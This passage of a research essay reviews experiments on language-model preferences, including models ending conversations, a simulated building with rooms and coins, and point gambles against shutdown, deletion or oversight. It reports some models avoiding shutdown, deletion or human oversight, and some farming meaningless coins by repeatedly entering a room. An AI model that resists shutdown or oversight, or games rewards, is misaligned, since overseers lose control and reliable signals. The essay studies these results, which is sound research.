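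Another experiment in the same card is harder to explain as refusal. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and let them talk freely. Without an exit, most of these conversations had drifted into profuse thanks, long silences and themes of cosmic unity by the thirtieth turn. When the copies could leave, they did so after about seven turns, usually once they had brought the discussion to a natural close. They rarely stayed for the later stages, though we might have concluded that they liked those stages if we had seen only the version without an exit.

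Anthropic has since given the choice to models in ordinary use. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) reports that the two models can leave chats in Anthropic's consumer apps in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Both the user and the consequence are real in these chats. But Anthropic intends the ability only for such cases, so a model that uses it as intended would reveal little about which ordinary conversations it would rather avoid.

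The models' stated views about exits are inconsistent. When Anthropic asked five models to choose between changes to their situation and minor helpfulness, they chose the ability to end interactions only 23 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any change. Yet Eleos found that Mythos Preview reliably mentioned wanting to leave some interactions, and Opus 4 left when it could. A model might value an exit only in the few conversations where it needs one, in which case its answer to a general question would understate the exit's value.

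### Rooms, letters and coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what three Claude models said they liked with which rooms they went into in a simulated building. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Then they placed it in the building, which had four rooms of letters from users. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, one held coding problems, one held repetitive tasks, and one held harsh criticism of the model. They described the model's role to it only as that of an AI agent reading letters.

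Each session started with a tour that showed the model the opening words of every letter, so it knew what each room contained. It could then move between rooms, read letters or wait. Going to a room had a consequence, because the model had to reply to each letter it read there.

Tagliabue and Dung then added coins. In one version, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In the other, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. An equal split among the rooms would give 25 per cent.

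| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, two of the models went to the rooms their answers suggested they would, which is better evidence than more answers would be. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly across the rooms, so its stated interests didn't predict where it went.

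The versions with coins are harder to interpret because nobody told the models what the coins were for, and the models could use them only to enter the rooms. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if a price rises tenfold, demand for most goods should fall close to zero, so a share of 25 per cent or more still suggests a strong preference. That argument assumes the coins were worth something.

The budget was also generous. Each model received 200 coins, and one payment let it read as many of a room's letters as it liked. Opus 4 still had at least 128 coins in every session where the researchers recorded its final balance. Going to a favourite room almost never meant giving up another. Prices took effect only after four letters, and Sonnet 4 read fewer than 14 per session on average, so it read a large part of its total before it had to pay.

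The rewards changed behaviour even though they were useless. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, mostly by walking in and out of the room of criticism. The coins came from entering the room, so it could collect them without opening a letter. Opus 4 also did this in some sessions. In another, it stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins. It later entered a room, read nothing, and went back to the hallway for the rest of the session.

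Sonnet 3.7 probably didn't value coins it couldn't use. Seeing a number rise after an action is probably enough to make a model repeat the action, as it might in a game. Anyone who makes a model give up points to get something else therefore has to show that the model isn't pursuing points out of habit.

### Three points or a shutdown

An experiment that preceded the token gambles used points as its only incentive. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to pick the number 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time instead.

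The study found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, and only five combinations met its criteria for a coherent one. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points in nearly every version, but gave them up when there was any chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only when the chance of deletion reached 50 per cent.

If Sonnet 4.5 believed the prompt, it was willing to accept a 40 per cent chance of deletion for one extra point. That would be a very strange preference, but the choice makes more sense given that the instructions told every model its goal was to maximise its points. A model that always picks 3 may not care about shutdown, or it may be following those instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues read a flat response as a sign that the model has no such preference structure, but obedience explains it at least as well.

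Some models reacted to the wording more than to the penalty. To check for this, the researchers included a severity of zero, at which picking 3 earned three points with no penalty. The curve they fitted to GPT-4o's answers about shutdown implies that it picked 3 only about 10 per cent of the time at zero severity. The mention of shutdown seems to have discouraged it from picking 3 even when no shutdown would follow.

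They also told the models that this was the final round, to test whether the models avoided the penalties only to keep earning points later. If so, the models should have become less cautious. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, and GPT-4o became more sensitive to oversight. This is some evidence that at least these two models were not avoiding the penalties only to earn later points.

The points and penalties existed only in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not deliver the outcomes, and that people outside a developer can't give a commercial model leisure time. The experiment therefore belongs with the vignettes, because it describes a penalty in detail but the model loses nothing whichever number it picks.

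### Paying a model

Paying a model puts something at stake in its choice only if the model values something the money can do. Most models have no account to receive the money and won't remember earning it. An experimenter could instead let the model choose which charity receives a donation. If she then makes the donation, the model's answer has an effect outside the conversation, unlike its answer to a hypothetical question.

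An experimenter who honours her offer makes the outcome real, but the model answers before she does so. A real offer and a false one can read identically, and a model that treats both as fiction will answer both the same way. To show that her offers are real, the experimenter could give the model tools to look up earlier receipts, or a record of offers she has honoured. There is also an ethical reason to honour offers. Mikaelson and colleagues note that AI welfare researchers advise against promising models rewards that never arrive.

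Directing someone else's money costs the model nothing, so an honoured donation could reveal which charity it prefers but not how much it would give up for it. An experimenter could measure that by attaching donations to work. Suppose the model can convert 80 temperatures and send $10 to one charity, or convert 160 and send $10 to another. Let $c$ be what the extra 80 conversions cost the model. It should take the longer list only if

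$$V(\text{second charity})-V(\text{first charity}) > c.$$

She would first have to offer both lists with the same charity to check whether the model picks the shorter one. If it doesn't, there is no sign that the model avoids extra work, and picking the longer list for the second charity would reveal less about its preference between the charities. Swapping the charities between the lists would show whether the model was choosing by charity or by length.

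### What a revealing choice requires

These experiments fail for different reasons, and each failure suggests a condition that a choice must meet to reveal a preference. The model must be able to do or get either option. Its answer must determine which one it does or gets. The model must also expect its answer to have that effect, because a consequence it doesn't anticipate can't influence its choice.

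A model has to give something up when it chooses an option, and researchers need evidence from outside the choice that the model is worse off without what it gave up. The coins don't meet this condition because they had no use and rarely ran out. The instructions must not favour an option, as instructions to maximise points did. Researchers also have to repeat the choice with different wordings and personas, since either can change the answer.

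| Design | Alternatives | What follows | Reason to expect it | What the model gives up | Neutral instructions | Wordings and personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak question | Two replies | Nothing | None | Nothing | Yes | Both varied; personas changed the ranking |
| Wang and colleagues, lists and questions | Two tasks | The model does the task | It does so in the same reply | The other task | Yes | One wording per experiment; no personas |
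| Wang and colleagues, jobs | Two tasks | The model starts the task | The prompt | The other task | Yes | One wording; no personas |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview tasks | Two tasks | The model does the task, except in one version | It does so in the same reply | The other task | Mostly | Six wordings; no personas |
| Anthropic, exits with simulated users | Stay or leave | The conversation ends | The model has the means to leave | The rest of the conversation | Not clear | Many kinds of user; no personas |
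| Tagliabue and Dung | Four rooms, or waiting | The model reads and answers letters | A tour of the rooms | Time, and coins with no use | Yes | One wording; no personas |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Three numbers | Nothing | None | Imaginary points | No | A final-round version; no personas |

The task choices come closest to choices in the sense of revealed preference theory. A model that picks a question and answers it has chosen between two things it could do, so a behaviourist can reasonably call the result a revealed preference. But the preference is about answering questions, and doesn't extend to other subjects such as poverty or kayaks.

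What the model gives up is the weakest part of every design, because there is no independent evidence that going without it left the model worse off. Biologists can show that a shock harms a hermit crab before they test how much shock it will accept for a better shell. For a model, the best available substitute may be to find something it avoids in many unrelated choices, such as long, tedious lists, and then test what would get the model to accept it.
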